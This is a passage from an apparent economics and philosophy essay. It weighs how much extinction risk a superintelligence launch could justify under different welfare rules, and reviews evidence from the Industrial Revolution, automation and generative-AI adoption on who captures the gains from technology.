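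- √((1−δ) × u) for each person, when the planner judges prospects
- (1−δ) × √u for each person, when the planner judges final outcomes

The table compares the resulting cutoffs when AI makes different groups ten times richer.

| Who becomes ten times richer | Adding up well-being | Priority, judging prospects | Priority, judging final outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 37% | 42% | 24% |
| Only the poor half | 35% | 40% | 22% |
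| Only the rich half | 5.6% | 4.7% | 2.4% |

If the gains from AI reach the poor, giving priority to the worse off raises the acceptable risk when the planner judges people's prospects, but lowers it when the planner judges final outcomes. In the example, extinction would leave everybody at zero, worse off than the poorest person now alive, so a planner who gives priority to the worst final outcomes gives most weight to preventing extinction.

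Both approaches have awkward consequences, which Marc Fleurbaey, a co-author of the climate study, analysed in *Assessing risky social situations* (2009). A planner who judges final outcomes can override what everyone wants even when no inequality arises. If ten people all start at average US consumption and could all become ten times richer, each would accept a risk of death of up to 13.0 percent. The planner in the table's last column would accept at most 6.7 percent, even though the ten would either all live equally well or all die.

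Judging a change only by people's prospects can hide an inequality that is certain to occur. In Fleurbaey's example, climate change will either help people at high latitudes and hurt those in the tropics, or do the reverse. Everyone may gain or lose, so nobody's expected well-being falls. A planner who looks only at prospects therefore considers the change harmless, even though the same planner would call either result a disaster once it happened.

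Fleurbaey proposed calculating the equally distributed equivalent for each final outcome, in well-being instead of consumption, and then averaging over the probabilities. For the ten people with identical gains, this restores the cutoff of 13.0 percent. In the table, it gives the same figures as judging prospects. The two rules differ when people don't yet know who will win. If chance decides which one person in ten gets another 1,400 years of life in the earlier case, a planner who judges prospects sees no inequality and accepts the same 77 percent risk as before. With square roots of remaining years, Fleurbaey's rule gives 55 percent.

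This rule has a drawback too, since Harsanyi's theorem shows that no rule can combine full respect for people's prospects, consistent social choice and a concern for equality. *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* (2015) describes economists as having hesitated between giving up social rationality and giving up the Pareto principle. Fleurbaey gave up part of the Pareto principle. Under his rule, the well-being of people the decision cannot affect, even those long dead, can also influence the result. He thought this less strange than it sounds, because it mostly discourages gambles that could leave people worse off than their ancestors.

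### One certain death or a shared fate

Suppose two people each face a 50 percent chance of death. A hazard could kill exactly one of them, kill each independently, or kill either both or neither. The expected number of deaths is one in every case. In the table, a survivor scores 6 and a person who dies scores 0.

| Hazard | No deaths | One death | Two deaths | Average well-being | Fleurbaey's rule with square roots |
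|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One surely dies | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3 | 1.5 |
| Independent risks | 25% | 50% | 25% | 3 | 2.25 |
| Both die or both live | 50% | 0% | 50% | 3 | 3 |

Each person has the same chance of dying under all three hazards, so a planner who adds up well-being is indifferent between them, as is one who looks only at each person's prospects. Fleurbaey's rule ranks the hazard in which both people live or die together best and the one in which exactly one person dies worst, because inequality is greatest when only one dies and disappears when both do. A rule designed to protect the worse off therefore ranks a 50 percent chance that both people die above the certain death of one.

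Ralph Keeney, who studied decisions about public safety, had found a similar conflict in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). He started from the idea that, other things being equal, it is better to spread risk evenly than to concentrate it on a few people. With two people, this means preferring independent 50 percent risks to the certain death of one. Let v(k) be the value of an outcome with k deaths. Then

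¼v(0) + ½v(1) + ¼v(2) > v(1)

which simplifies to

½v(0) + ½v(2) > v(1)

Anyone who prefers to spread the risk must therefore also prefer a 50% chance of two deaths, and otherwise none, to one certain death. Keeney proved in general that people who want this kind of equity must be willing to gamble on the number of deaths, and that this preference conflicts with a special aversion to catastrophes.

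Most people seem to be averse to catastrophe. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott asked people to compare the certain loss of one unidentified life in a population of N with an independent 1-in-N risk of death for each person, and reported that a majority showed catastrophe aversion, at least in this kind of choice. In a large population, the independent risks would give about a 37 percent chance that nobody dies and a 26 percent chance that two or more people do.

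People may also care about more than one kind of fairness. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), Keeney and Winkler separated the fairness of the process that exposes people to danger from the fairness of the deaths that result. In *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (1984), Fishburn worked out which of six equity principles a planner can hold together in a two-person society like the one above.

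### Why extinction could be worse than the sum of deaths

The preference for a shared fate does not transfer easily from two people to all of humanity. Fleurbaey assumed a fixed population that already includes any future people who matter. He suggested that catastrophe avoidance is attractive only because people worry that a disaster for one generation might prevent later ones from existing. He saw this as a reason to distrust the appeal of catastrophe avoidance in his model, where a disaster cannot change who will exist. Human extinction, however, would certainly prevent later generations from existing.

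Jones's planner treats a 10 percent chance that all eight billion people die as equivalent to the certain death of 800 million, but the second disaster leaves 7.2 billion people who can have children and rebuild. Suppose we also count one later generation, which would number eight billion even if 800 million people died now. The 10 percent chance of extinction then carries an expected loss of 1.6 billion lives, twice the loss from the certain deaths, and each further generation widens the gap.

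This argument assumes that it is a loss when people never come to exist. Many philosophers reject that, and Bostrom's calculations leave future people out. Others would say that extinction is worse because it ends languages, sciences and traditions that many people hope will outlast them. But killing 800 million people for certain would be horrifying in a way that expected numbers do not capture, and it would divide humanity into victims and survivors.

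Counting future generations leaves the risk cutoff unchanged if AI would benefit them in the same proportion as people today, because they then cancel out of the calculation, as population size does. The cutoff falls if future generations would have become rich without AI, or if extinction is bad for reasons beyond anyone's lost well-being. If that further loss were as large as all present well-being, the cutoff for a tenfold gain for everyone (with γ = 2) would fall from 13.0 to 7.0 percent.

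### Bostrom's case for hurrying

Bostrom's prioritarian case for an earlier launch is that people who are poor, sick or old have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well, and that the sick and the old also have less time to wait for better odds. If their interests count for more than other people's, the best launch date is earlier. He argued that poor people also have fewer years left on average, even though poor countries have younger populations, because the gap in life expectancy outweighs the difference in age.

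The claim that the worse off have less to lose is doubtful. People who are old or ill do have fewer years left. For the poor, the claim depends on counting a poor person's death as a smaller loss, which is the weakest part of these models. For the sick, it depends on how they rate their own lives. Bostrom himself cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. They evidently valued a year in their current health almost as much as a year in excellent health.

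The worse off have more to gain from AI only if the gains reach them, and Bostrom left aside whether they would. In the example with a poor and a rich half, giving priority to the worse off makes a planner who judges people's prospects accept more risk when everyone becomes richer, but less when only the rich half does. A prioritarian who expects the gains to go to the rich should therefore be more cautious than someone who simply adds up well-being.

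Having little time to wait also makes late access more costly. Take one person who can expect to live ten more years and another who can expect 60, with Bostrom's 1,400 years after treatment and a 3 percent discount rate. These are the highest risks of immediate death that each would accept for the launch:

| When treatment arrives | Ten years left | Sixty years left |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 76% | 34% |
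| Twenty years later | 19% | 17% |

With immediate access, a person with ten expected years left would accept more than twice as much risk as one with 60. With a 20-year delay, the difference nearly disappears, because only about one in seven people with ten expected years left would live long enough to be treated. If poorer patients waited 20 years while richer ones got treatment at launch, a poorer person with ten expected years left would accept less risk (19 percent) than a richer person with 60 (34 percent). Without discounting, nearly everyone would accept an enormous risk even for delayed treatment, for the reasons given earlier.

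Bostrom's conclusion also relies on weighting people by how badly off they would be without superintelligence, which resembles judging their prospects rather than their final outcomes. A planner who gives priority to the worst final outcomes would be more cautious, even if the gains reached everyone.

### Whether the old or the young are worse off

Age complicates the argument, because it is unclear whether an old person is worse off than a young one. Bostrom considered four ways to decide.

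| What makes a person worse off | Who gets priority | Effect on the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer years left to live | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| Fewer years lived so far | The young | Later, though other disadvantaged groups may outweigh this |
| A shorter total life | Mostly older people in rich countries, unclear in poor ones | Earlier in rich countries |
| Not having reached about 70 (the "full cup") | The young | Significantly later |

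He rejected counting only the years already lived. If a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without a drug that would let them live to 50, and only one dose is available, it seems wrong to say that the child has the stronger claim merely for having lived less time. Counting total lifespan treats them equally, since both would die at 30 without the drug.

Judging who is worse off by total lifespan favours older people in rich countries, because children there can expect decades of medical progress and will probably live longer in total than people now in middle age. Bostrom estimated that people who are now about 80 have the shortest total lives. People older than that have already outlived most of their generation. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the pattern harder to work out.

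On the "full cup" view, a life is full after about 70 years, and more years add little. A very long life is then worth much less, and the young have the most to lose from a failed launch because they have not yet had 70 years. Bostrom replied that old age seems less valuable now because it often brings illness, loneliness and dependence, which superintelligence might remove. The hospital patients valued more life even without those improvements, which supports his reply.

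But his reply does not remove the reason to give the young priority. A failed launch would kill a ten-year-old after ten years of life and an 80-year-old after 80. If total lifespan matters and the planner judges final outcomes, the children killed by a failed launch are among the worst-off people across all possible futures. A planner can reach this conclusion without believing that life loses its value at 70.

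Many people also care about relatives of other ages. An old person might want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, and a young person might want an earlier one for a parent's. Bostrom thought these concerns would roughly cancel out. If the old get priority, their wishes for their grandchildren also get extra weight, which would move the best date slightly later.

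## Who captured the gains from earlier technologies

The risk cutoff depends heavily on how many people gain from AI, and the examples so far have used invented proportions. Past technologies offer some evidence about realistic proportions. Economists have studied how the gains from innovation were divided between inventors and users, owners and workers, and rich and poor countries. They measured different things over different periods, so their percentages can't be simply combined, and some of their findings seem to contradict each other.

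### Inventors and everyone else

In a 2004 working paper on US business from 1948 to 2001, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations to society. He was measuring Schumpeterian profits, the extra profits a firm earns from an innovation, above a normal return on its investment, before competitors catch up. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) extended the work to major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction.

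If an innovation makes a product cheaper to produce, the firm can pass on the saving as a lower price, or keep the price up and earn more. Nordhaus therefore used the relationship between productivity growth and profits across the whole economy, rather than following individual inventions, to work out how much of the savings firms kept. He estimated that innovators initially kept about 7 percent, and judged that competition then eroded about a fifth of their extra profit each year. The saving itself lasts because the cheaper method remains known.

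A simplified version of the calculation shows how 7 percent turns into 2. Let α be the share of the saving that the innovator keeps at first, λ the rate at which competitors erode it, and d the discount rate minus the growth rate of the economy. The innovator's share of the total value, discounted to the present, is

share = α × d / (d + λ)

With α at 7 percent, λ at 20 percent and d at 9 percent, the share is 2.2 percent. A lower discount rate reduces the share further because it puts more weight on the distant future, when the extra profits have gone.

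Nordhaus's 2 percent estimate excludes the normal return on capital, so a company can earn large ordinary profits from a new technology without adding to that figure. It also excludes the higher salaries innovative firms pay, and because it averages over all US business, it doesn't show that a few inventors became very rich. On the other hand, productivity statistics miss much of the consumer surplus from wholly new products, which is the difference between what users would be willing to pay and what they do pay. Including it would make the innovators' share even smaller. Nordhaus also did not estimate who received the other 98 percent, which could in principle have gone to everybody or only a few.

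The innovators' share is so low because other firms copy them. AI may be harder to copy than most inventions if it requires computing equipment that only a few companies can afford. If a firm kept half of the saving at first and lost only 5 percent of its extra profit each year, it would capture 32 percent of the value by the same formula. So the 2 percent is a reasonable guess for AI only if AI companies end up competing about as strongly as American businesses generally have.

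### Workers inside innovative firms

Employees of an innovative firm may share in the rewards, and Nordhaus's profit figures leave out their share. In *Who Profits from Patents?*, Kline, Petkova and colleagues measured this share by linking US patent applications from roughly 2001 to 2011 to the tax records of firms and their workers. They compared first-time applicants whose applications the patent office initially allowed with those whose applications it initially rejected. Within the same technological field and year, the two groups had been on similar paths before the decision, so later differences probably come from the patent.

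Most patents are worth little, and patents with a low predicted value had no detectable effect on the firms or their workers. Patents in the top fifth by predicted value raised a firm's surplus (its wage bill plus its earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation) by about $12,400 per worker per year. Average pay rose by about $3,700, so workers received roughly 30 cents of every extra dollar of surplus.

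The raises were very unequal. People who had worked at the firm since the year of the application earned about $7,800 more a year, a rise of 11 percent. For each extra dollar of surplus per worker, their pay rose by 61 cents, or by 48 cents excluding inventors. Company officers and people in the top half of the firm's pay scale gained most, and men gained more than women. Starting pay for new recruits did not change.

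Kline and colleagues attribute this to the cost of replacing experienced employees at firms that do specialised work. They estimate that finding and training a replacement costs about as much as a new recruit earns in a year. Firms therefore share the proceeds with the employees they most need to keep, and those employees did become less likely to leave after a valuable patent.

If every innovative firm divided its surplus this way, adding the employees' part to Nordhaus's estimate would raise it from 2.2 percent to only about 3 percent. The study covers mostly small firms (the median one had 17 workers), so it is weak evidence about the large companies that develop AI. More seriously, the explanation depends on workers being hard to replace. A firm with an AI system that could do a senior engineer's job would have much less reason to share its surplus with the engineer.

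### Sixty years of slow wage growth in Britain

Workers are also consumers, so if users receive nearly all the value of innovation, wages should buy more as productivity rises. In Britain during the Industrial Revolution, that took more than half a century. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared the standard estimates of British output with the most widely used index of real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living).

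| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

The title "Engels' Pause" refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of the English working class in 1845, just as the pause was ending. The average real wage did not grow from 1800 to 1830, so someone who started work at 15 in 1800 was 45 before it began to rise. Meanwhile, the rate of profit rose from about 10 percent to more than 20 percent, and capital owners' share of national income rose from about 20 percent to over 40 percent. Workers' share fell from about 60 percent to about half, and returned to its old level by around 1900.

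In the earlier one-shot formula with γ = 2, a 46 percent gain in output per worker would justify a risk of 5.0 percent, and a 12 percent gain in wages would justify 1.8 percent. A planner who looked only at output per worker would therefore accept nearly three times as much risk as the average worker would.

Allen explains both the pause in wage growth and the later rise with a growth model in which people save mainly out of profits and rents. New technology such as mechanical spinning made each worker more productive but required more capital (machines, buildings and cities). Capital was scarce, so its owners could charge more for it. They reinvested part of their profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the new technology. From then on, wages rose with productivity. In a simulation without population growth, wages hardly lagged behind output, because the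 country did not also have to equip a growing workforce. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly, so population growth alone cannot explain the pause.

Historians disagree about how large the pause in wage growth was. Gregory Clark has argued that wages rose faster than in Allen's series and output more slowly, which would make workers the main winners of the Industrial Revolution. Allen replied that Clark's result depends on a new price index that is worse in some respects than the old one, and that Clark's wage series also shows a pause, with a smaller shift from labour to capital. Allen calculated profits as what was left of output after wages and rents, so his profit figures depend heavily on the choice of series. If wages were higher than he thought, profits were lower.

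*Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2022) uses newer data and supports only half of Allen's account. It finds that output per worker did grow faster than what workers could buy with their pay, but that the labour share changed little. Both can be true if workers buy different goods from the ones they make. A cotton worker's pay might keep up with the value of the cloth while food becomes more expensive relative to cloth. In that case, less of the gain that workers missed went to mill owners than Allen believed, and more went to buyers of cheap manufactured goods, in Britain or abroad.

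Other economists had already blamed the pause on high food prices, which they attributed to bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws that restricted grain imports until 1846. Allen considered these incidental because his model reproduces the pause without them. He also calculated the labour share in current prices to check that price changes weren't causing the result. It still fell, from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. That is about half the fall in his main series, which brings him closer to Crafts than their argument suggests. In both accounts, workers waited decades before their wages could buy much more.

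The wage recovery after 1840 is the part of this history least likely to repeat with AI. In Allen's model, capital and labour are poor substitutes because a spinning machine is no use without people to run it, so more capital eventually pushed wages up. If AI systems can do most work themselves, more capital means workers face more competition, and owners can reinvest their profits indefinitely without raising anyone's pay. Allen remarks that technical progress of this type acts like faster population growth. AI that replaces people would resemble an enormous increase in the workforce, which in his model prolongs the pause in wage growth.

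### Automation, wages and wealth since 1980

American incomes have again grown unevenly over the past 40 years. The economy grew by about 2 percent a year, but the lower half of incomes stagnated. Incomes doubled at the 95th percentile and tripled for the top 1 percent.

In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo traced part of the rise in inequality to displacement, a fall in people's income or share of income because a new technology replaces their work or capital. They divided US workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as education, age and sex. For each group, they estimated how much of its work in 1980 consisted of routine tasks in industries that later automated quickly. Wages fell furthest behind in the groups that lost the most tasks, and these losses account for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure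 between 1980 and 2016. The pattern remained when they controlled for weaker unions and the growing market power of large firms.

These are relative changes, so they do not show how many workers became poorer in absolute terms. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that the productivity gains were modest. An employer will buy a machine even if it is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces, but customers then save very little.

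Workers displaced by the machines of the 1980s and 1990s could still move to other tasks, although their competition for those tasks pushed down wages. AI that can do most tasks would leave displaced workers fewer alternatives. It might also be far more productive than those machines, so both workers' losses and customers' savings could be much larger.

Wages are only part of the explanation, since rich people get much of their income from capital. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) studies how automation affects the return on wealth. It starts from a weakness of models with one representative household, in which savers supply as much capital as anyone wants at a fixed long-run return. Automation may raise the return in these models, but new savings bring it back down, so the owners of capital get no lasting increase in their rate of return and more of the gain reaches workers.

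Moll and colleagues instead assume that families sometimes lose their fortunes, for example because of a bad investment or because heirs spend the money. Capital then never becomes plentiful enough to push the return all the way back down. In the simplest version of their model,

r − ρ = p × γ × (capital's share of income)

where r is the return on wealth, ρ is the discount rate, p is the annual chance of losing a fortune and γ is the same curvature parameter as before. Suppose p is 4 percent and γ is 2. If automation raises capital's share from 20 to 30 percent, the return rises from 1.6 to 2.4 percentage points above the discount rate, and it stays there. People who already own wealth then get richer faster. Workers may see no gain at all, because part of the extra productivity goes to owners for good.

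Moll and colleagues tested whether this could matter in practice by simulating the automation of routine jobs since 1980 in a more detailed version of the model. In the simulation, real wages fell at the bottom and in the middle, while capital income at the top grew sharply. Their index of inequality among the rich rose from 0.54 to 0.65, about 75 percent of the increase other economists had estimated from US data. This means that the average income of the top 1 percent went from roughly 3.5 to 4.5 times that of the top 10 percent.

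That 75 percent probably overstates the effect of automation, because Moll and colleagues chose the amount of automation to explain the whole fall in the US labour share, which may have had other causes. Interest rates on government bonds have fallen since 1980, which is an obvious objection to their theory. They answer that wealthy investors hold mostly riskier assets, and estimate that the return on those investors' wealth rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points.

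This mechanism does not depend on workers finding new jobs, so it applies to AI better than Allen's recovery does. In the simple version of the model, the index of inequality equals capital's share of income. If AI replaced most labour and that share approached 100 percent, the index would approach 1, meaning that practically all income would go to a tiny group. This is not a forecast, because it applies a formula for the automation of routine jobs to an economy that has never existed. But it suggests that a model with one average household is least reliable for AI, the technology these risk calculations are about.

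### Rich and poor shoppers

Even if most of the value of innovation reaches users, it matters which users. Queens had always had silk stockings, and Schumpeter thought capitalism's achievement was to bring them within reach of factory girls. Many products, including cars, have spread from richer to poorer buyers in this way. Jaravel (2018), in *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, found that products in US shops from 2004 to 2015 did not fit this pattern.

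He used purchase records from about 50,000 households that scanned the barcode of everything they bought, and compared households earning under roughly $20,000 a year with those earning over $100,000. The table shows how much faster prices rose for the poorest fifth than for the richest fifth.

| What the comparison covers | Extra inflation for the poorest fifth, per year |
|---|---|
| Products on sale in consecutive years | 0.66 points |
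| The same, allowing for new and discontinued products | 0.88 points |
| All spending, including housing and services | 0.37 points |

The last row comes from less detailed data, in which rich and poor households pay the same price for each type of product. Even so, the difference in the cost of living adds up to about 4 percent over the 11 years.

Jaravel argues that companies design new products for customers whose spending is growing, and in the United States those were increasingly the rich. The new products compete with similar existing ones and push down their prices. Organic spinach, for instance, cost 60 percent more than ordinary spinach in 2004 but only 7 percent more in 2015. Cheaper organic food also held down the official food price index, which the government uses to set food stamp payments. Those payments therefore rose more slowly, even though most recipients do not buy organic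 food.

The same pattern could also arise if falling prices attracted richer customers. To rule this out, Jaravel used changes in population. Age groups, for example, buy different things, so when one grows faster than another, demand for its favourite products rises for reasons unrelated to prices. When demand for a product grew 1 percentage point faster, its inflation rate was 0.42 percentage points lower. He calculates that this effect accounts for more than half of the inflation gap between rich and poor.

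The poor did not necessarily lose from this, since new products can benefit them too, but more slowly. The differences are small compared with the changes in wages and returns on wealth. But they add up over time, and because of them, average price statistics overstate how much poorer households have gained.

If AI concentrated income further, companies would have even more reason to design products for the rich. Software may be an exception, because a program that costs almost nothing to supply to one more user is worth selling to poor customers as well, or giving away. The gains from AI services could therefore be more evenly spread than the gains from products aimed at richer customers, such as organic spinach.

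### Late arrival and light use in poorer countries

In 1820, average income in Western countries (here including Japan) was 1.9 times the average elsewhere. By 2000 it was 7.2 times the average elsewhere, even though most major technologies had by then reached nearly every country. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, looked for the reason in the history of 25 technologies in 139 countries.

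Graphs of the number of telephone lines over time, relative to the size of the economy, have much the same shape in different countries. Some curves lie further to the right because the telephone arrived later, and some lie lower because people used it less once it arrived. Comin and Mestieri used these two shifts to separate how long a country took to adopt a technology from how intensively it then used it. On average, the delay was 42 years, and non-Western countries used technologies 47 percent as intensively as Western ones.

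Over the past 200 years, poor countries have caught up in how soon they adopt a technology but have fallen further behind in how much they use it. When Comin and Mestieri put these trends into a growth model, the simulated income gap between Western and other countries grew by a factor of 2.9 between 1820 and 2000, about 75 percent of the actual increase. Late adoption explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and lower use explains the divergence in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri did not try to explain why poor countries used technology less. The reason could be a lack of complementary investment, such as roads for lorries, or a lack of credit, or interest groups that block competitors.

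Digital technology may have changed the pattern. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo applied the same method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones and renewable energy. The average delay fell from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for those after 2000. On average, developing countries still use technologies only 53 percent as intensively as advanced countries do, but the gap has begun to narrow for the newest technologies. *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?*, from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, adds that growth rates in rich and poor countries have also converged since the 1990s. It suggests a link with digital technology but leaves the question to further research. The newest technologies have had only two decades to spread, so it's too early to know whether poor countries will eventually use them as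 much as rich ones do.

Delay would reduce the risk worth taking much more than light use would. With γ = 2 and a 2 percent discount rate, as before, a person who starts at average US consumption and becomes ten times richer would accept a risk of 13.0 percent if the gain came at once, 10.0 percent if it came after 15 years and 6.1 percent if it came after 42 years. If light use made the person only five times richer, but immediately, the cutoff would still be 11.8 percent, again because utility has a ceiling.

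AI will probably spread after only a short delay, because it can run on phones and internet connections that people already have. But using AI is different from earning an income from it. Many poor countries compete in world markets mainly through low wages, and they would lose that advantage if AI could do the same work for less. None of the 25 technologies in Comin and Mestieri's data threatened most kinds of work at once, so their results provide little evidence about this danger.

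### How users can gain while workers lose

Nordhaus's estimate that 98 percent of the gains go to people other than the innovator and Allen's finding of decades of slow wage growth can both be right, because a technology can benefit nearly everyone as a customer while costing some people more as workers. Suppose a hundred people each consume $40,000 a year. A new machine lowers prices, which is worth $5,200 a year to each of them. Ten of them used to do the machine's job and now earn $12,000 less in other work. The inventor, who is not one of the hundred, keeps $8,000.

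| | Change in pay | Value of lower prices | Overall change | Own cutoff, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninety other people | 0 | +$5,200 | +$5,200 (13%) | 1.9% |
| Ten former workers | −$12,000 | +$5,200 | −$6,800 (17%) | None |

The net gain to society is $408,000, and the inventor gets 2 percent of it, as in Nordhaus's estimate. The ten former workers are still a sixth poorer. A planner who added up the well-being of all hundred people would accept a risk of 1.4 percent for this machine, and an average person who received the average gain would accept 1.5 percent. As long as the losers are few and the lower prices reach everyone, the average gain is a good guide to the risk the planner would accept, but not to the risk the losers would accept.

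The losers become harder to see in the statistics over time. Suppose the ten find work at their old pay after 20 years. A family that cared about its descendants as much as about itself, and discounted the future at 2 percent, would come out very slightly ahead. But a worker aged 45 when the machine arrives would be worse off for the rest of their career. By the time pay recovers, most of the people who benefit are new workers who never had the old job.

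The calculation changes if AI replaces most labour, because most people would then be in the position of the ten. Suppose 90 percent of people live mainly on wages and lose 60 percent of their income, while prices fall by half. They can then buy only 80 percent of what they used to consume. With γ = 2, average well-being falls from 6 to below 5.9, even if the other 10 percent, who own the AI, become infinitely rich. The planner would reject this technology even if it carried no risk of extinction. Under logarithmic utility, it would be worth having only if the owners became more than about seven times richer.

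If prices fell by 90 percent instead of half, the same ninety people would be four times as rich as before, despite losing most of their income, and each would accept a risk of up to 11 percent with γ = 2. Prices might fall that far for anything AI can make cheaply, but that is much less likely for land and housing. People who spend most of their money on rent would gain little from cheap software, just as cheap cloth helped British workers little when food was expensive.

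## Who is capturing the gains from AI so far

Users have gained a good deal from generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images and computer code), and most pay little or nothing for it. Some young workers are probably worse off because of it. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, still spend more than they take in, so their owners' gains are largely expected future profits.

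### What the tools are worth to users

Official statistics value a product at its price, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing to GDP however useful it is. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated the consumer surplus by offering 1,908 American AI users money to give up all AI tools for a month. In March 2026, they offered each user one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. From the share who accepted each amount, they calculated that the average user would need $124.50, up from $98 in July 2025. For 115 million adult users, that comes to $172 billion a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026, based on a later survey. The increase since March came from new users, while the average valuation fell slightly.

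The median user would give up the tools for only $11.40 a month. If we draw the economists' type of demand curve through the mean and median valuations, the fifth of users who value AI most receive nearly four-fifths of the surplus, and the half who value it least receive about 1 percent. These shares are rough. Each person answered only one offer, so careless answers would make valuations look more spread out than they are. But 12 percent of participants refused even $500, and the calculation caps the value of their access at that amount, which could make valuations look less spread out.

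In the earlier one-shot formula, with γ = 2 and consumption of $40,000 a year, the average user's gain of $124.50 a month justifies a 0.6 percent risk of extinction, while the median user's gain of $11.40 justifies 0.06 percent. A planner who treated the average gain as typical would therefore accept ten times as much risk for today's tools as the median user would.

Among AI users, income was only weakly related to how much they valued the tools, and having a college degree was not related at all. Frequent users valued the tools much more than infrequent ones, and people who used them at work valued them more than people who did not. If a rich and a poor user both value AI at $50 a month, the poorer one gains more as a share of consumption. Much of the inequality arises because lower-income Americans are less likely to use chatbots at all, as the Pew survey found.

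People's answers about a hypothetical payment may differ from what they would really accept. The estimate also covers only users, leaving out harm to other people and businesses' gains or losses.

### Use in rich and poor countries

Microsoft estimates that 27.5 percent of working-age people in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4 percent in the Global South (*Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights*, 2026). In the second quarter the shares were 28.8 and 16.2 percent, according to a Chinese news report on Microsoft's figures (IT之家, *微软报告*, 2026). Microsoft bases its estimates on anonymous data that its software collects, and adjusts for people's access to devices and for use on phones. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

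The report finds that the gap widened from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points. But the number of users per head grew by about 5 percent in both the North and the South, so people in the North remain roughly 1.8 times as likely to use AI. That gap is small compared with those for many earlier technologies, which took decades to reach poor countries. Income does not explain all of it, since the United States, at 33 percent, ranks only 21st, far behind Singapore at 64 percent.

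The gap between rich and poor countries is larger for the amount of use. Anthropic publishes an index of how people use its AI system, Claude. In 2025 data, it found that a country with 1 percent more GDP per person had about 0.7 percent more Claude use per person. At that rate, people in a country ten times as rich use Claude about five times as much. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that use was still very uneven across the world but was becoming more even across US states, and that the states could reach equal use per person within two to five years. Anthropic (2026) also reported that people in the poorest countries use Claude for coursework more than people elsewhere do, so some of their gains may come later, through better education.

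Early users of AI may keep their advantage over later ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that people who have used Claude for longer get better results from it. They may have learned to use it well, but people who got poor results at the start are also more likely to have stopped using it.

In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) used the same index to estimate which workers save time. They took five samples of about a million Claude conversations each, from January 2025 to February 2026, and matched the conversations to tasks in different occupations. For each task, they multiplied the hours saved by local wages, then scaled up the total to account for Claude's market share. They estimated that the time saved is worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent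 of GDP in the 86 countries they covered, but the estimate ranges from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion under other assumptions about market share.

The $2.7 trillion probably overstates the gain. A conversation about modifying software counts as saving 3.2 hours of a programmer's time, even if nobody would have paid a programmer to do the job without AI. Fan and Nguyen call the figure indicative, and cite a survey in four rich countries where most firms reported no measurable effect on productivity or employment. Some economists now see an effect in national data. In March 2026, Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that revised US statistics were showing signs of gains from AI.

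The evidence on who saves time is more useful. Fan and Nguyen calculated an index that is zero when AI use is spread across high-paid and low-paid occupations in proportion to employment, and approaches 1 when the best-paid occupations account for nearly all of it. It was 0.49 in the United States and 0.98 in Tanzania, where professionals make up less than 5 percent of workers. Claude's users have included unusually many software engineers, which may exaggerate the concentration. The index fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110 over the following three months.

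Tanzania resembles the earlier example in which one person in ten gained, but the share who gain is even smaller. More people may benefit through better public services or cheaper products. But the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* says that weak electricity supplies, poor internet connections and skill shortages make it harder for many countries to turn access to AI into productivity or jobs. The World Bank recommends cheap, specialised AI adapted to local languages. The United Nations Development Programme warned in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) that AI could reverse a long period in which poorer countries were catching up. Free digital services have sometimes had the opposite effect, and Collis concluded from research on earlier digital goods that they reduce inequality in well-being between countries.

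### Beginners who gain skill and lose openings

Within a single occupation, AI has often helped the least skilled workers most. Fan and Nguyen summarise two of the best-known experiments. In a customer-service call centre, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent on average, and less experienced agents improved most. In a test of professional writing, ChatGPT cut writing time by 40 percent and narrowed the quality gap between weaker and stronger writers. Teaching may work differently, since in Google DeepMind's 2026 trial of an AI tutor in Sierra Leone, the students who were already stronger gained most.

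These results are compatible with Fan and Nguyen's finding that workers in high-paid occupations save the most time. AI can narrow the gap between two call-centre agents and still help programmers more than it helps either agent.

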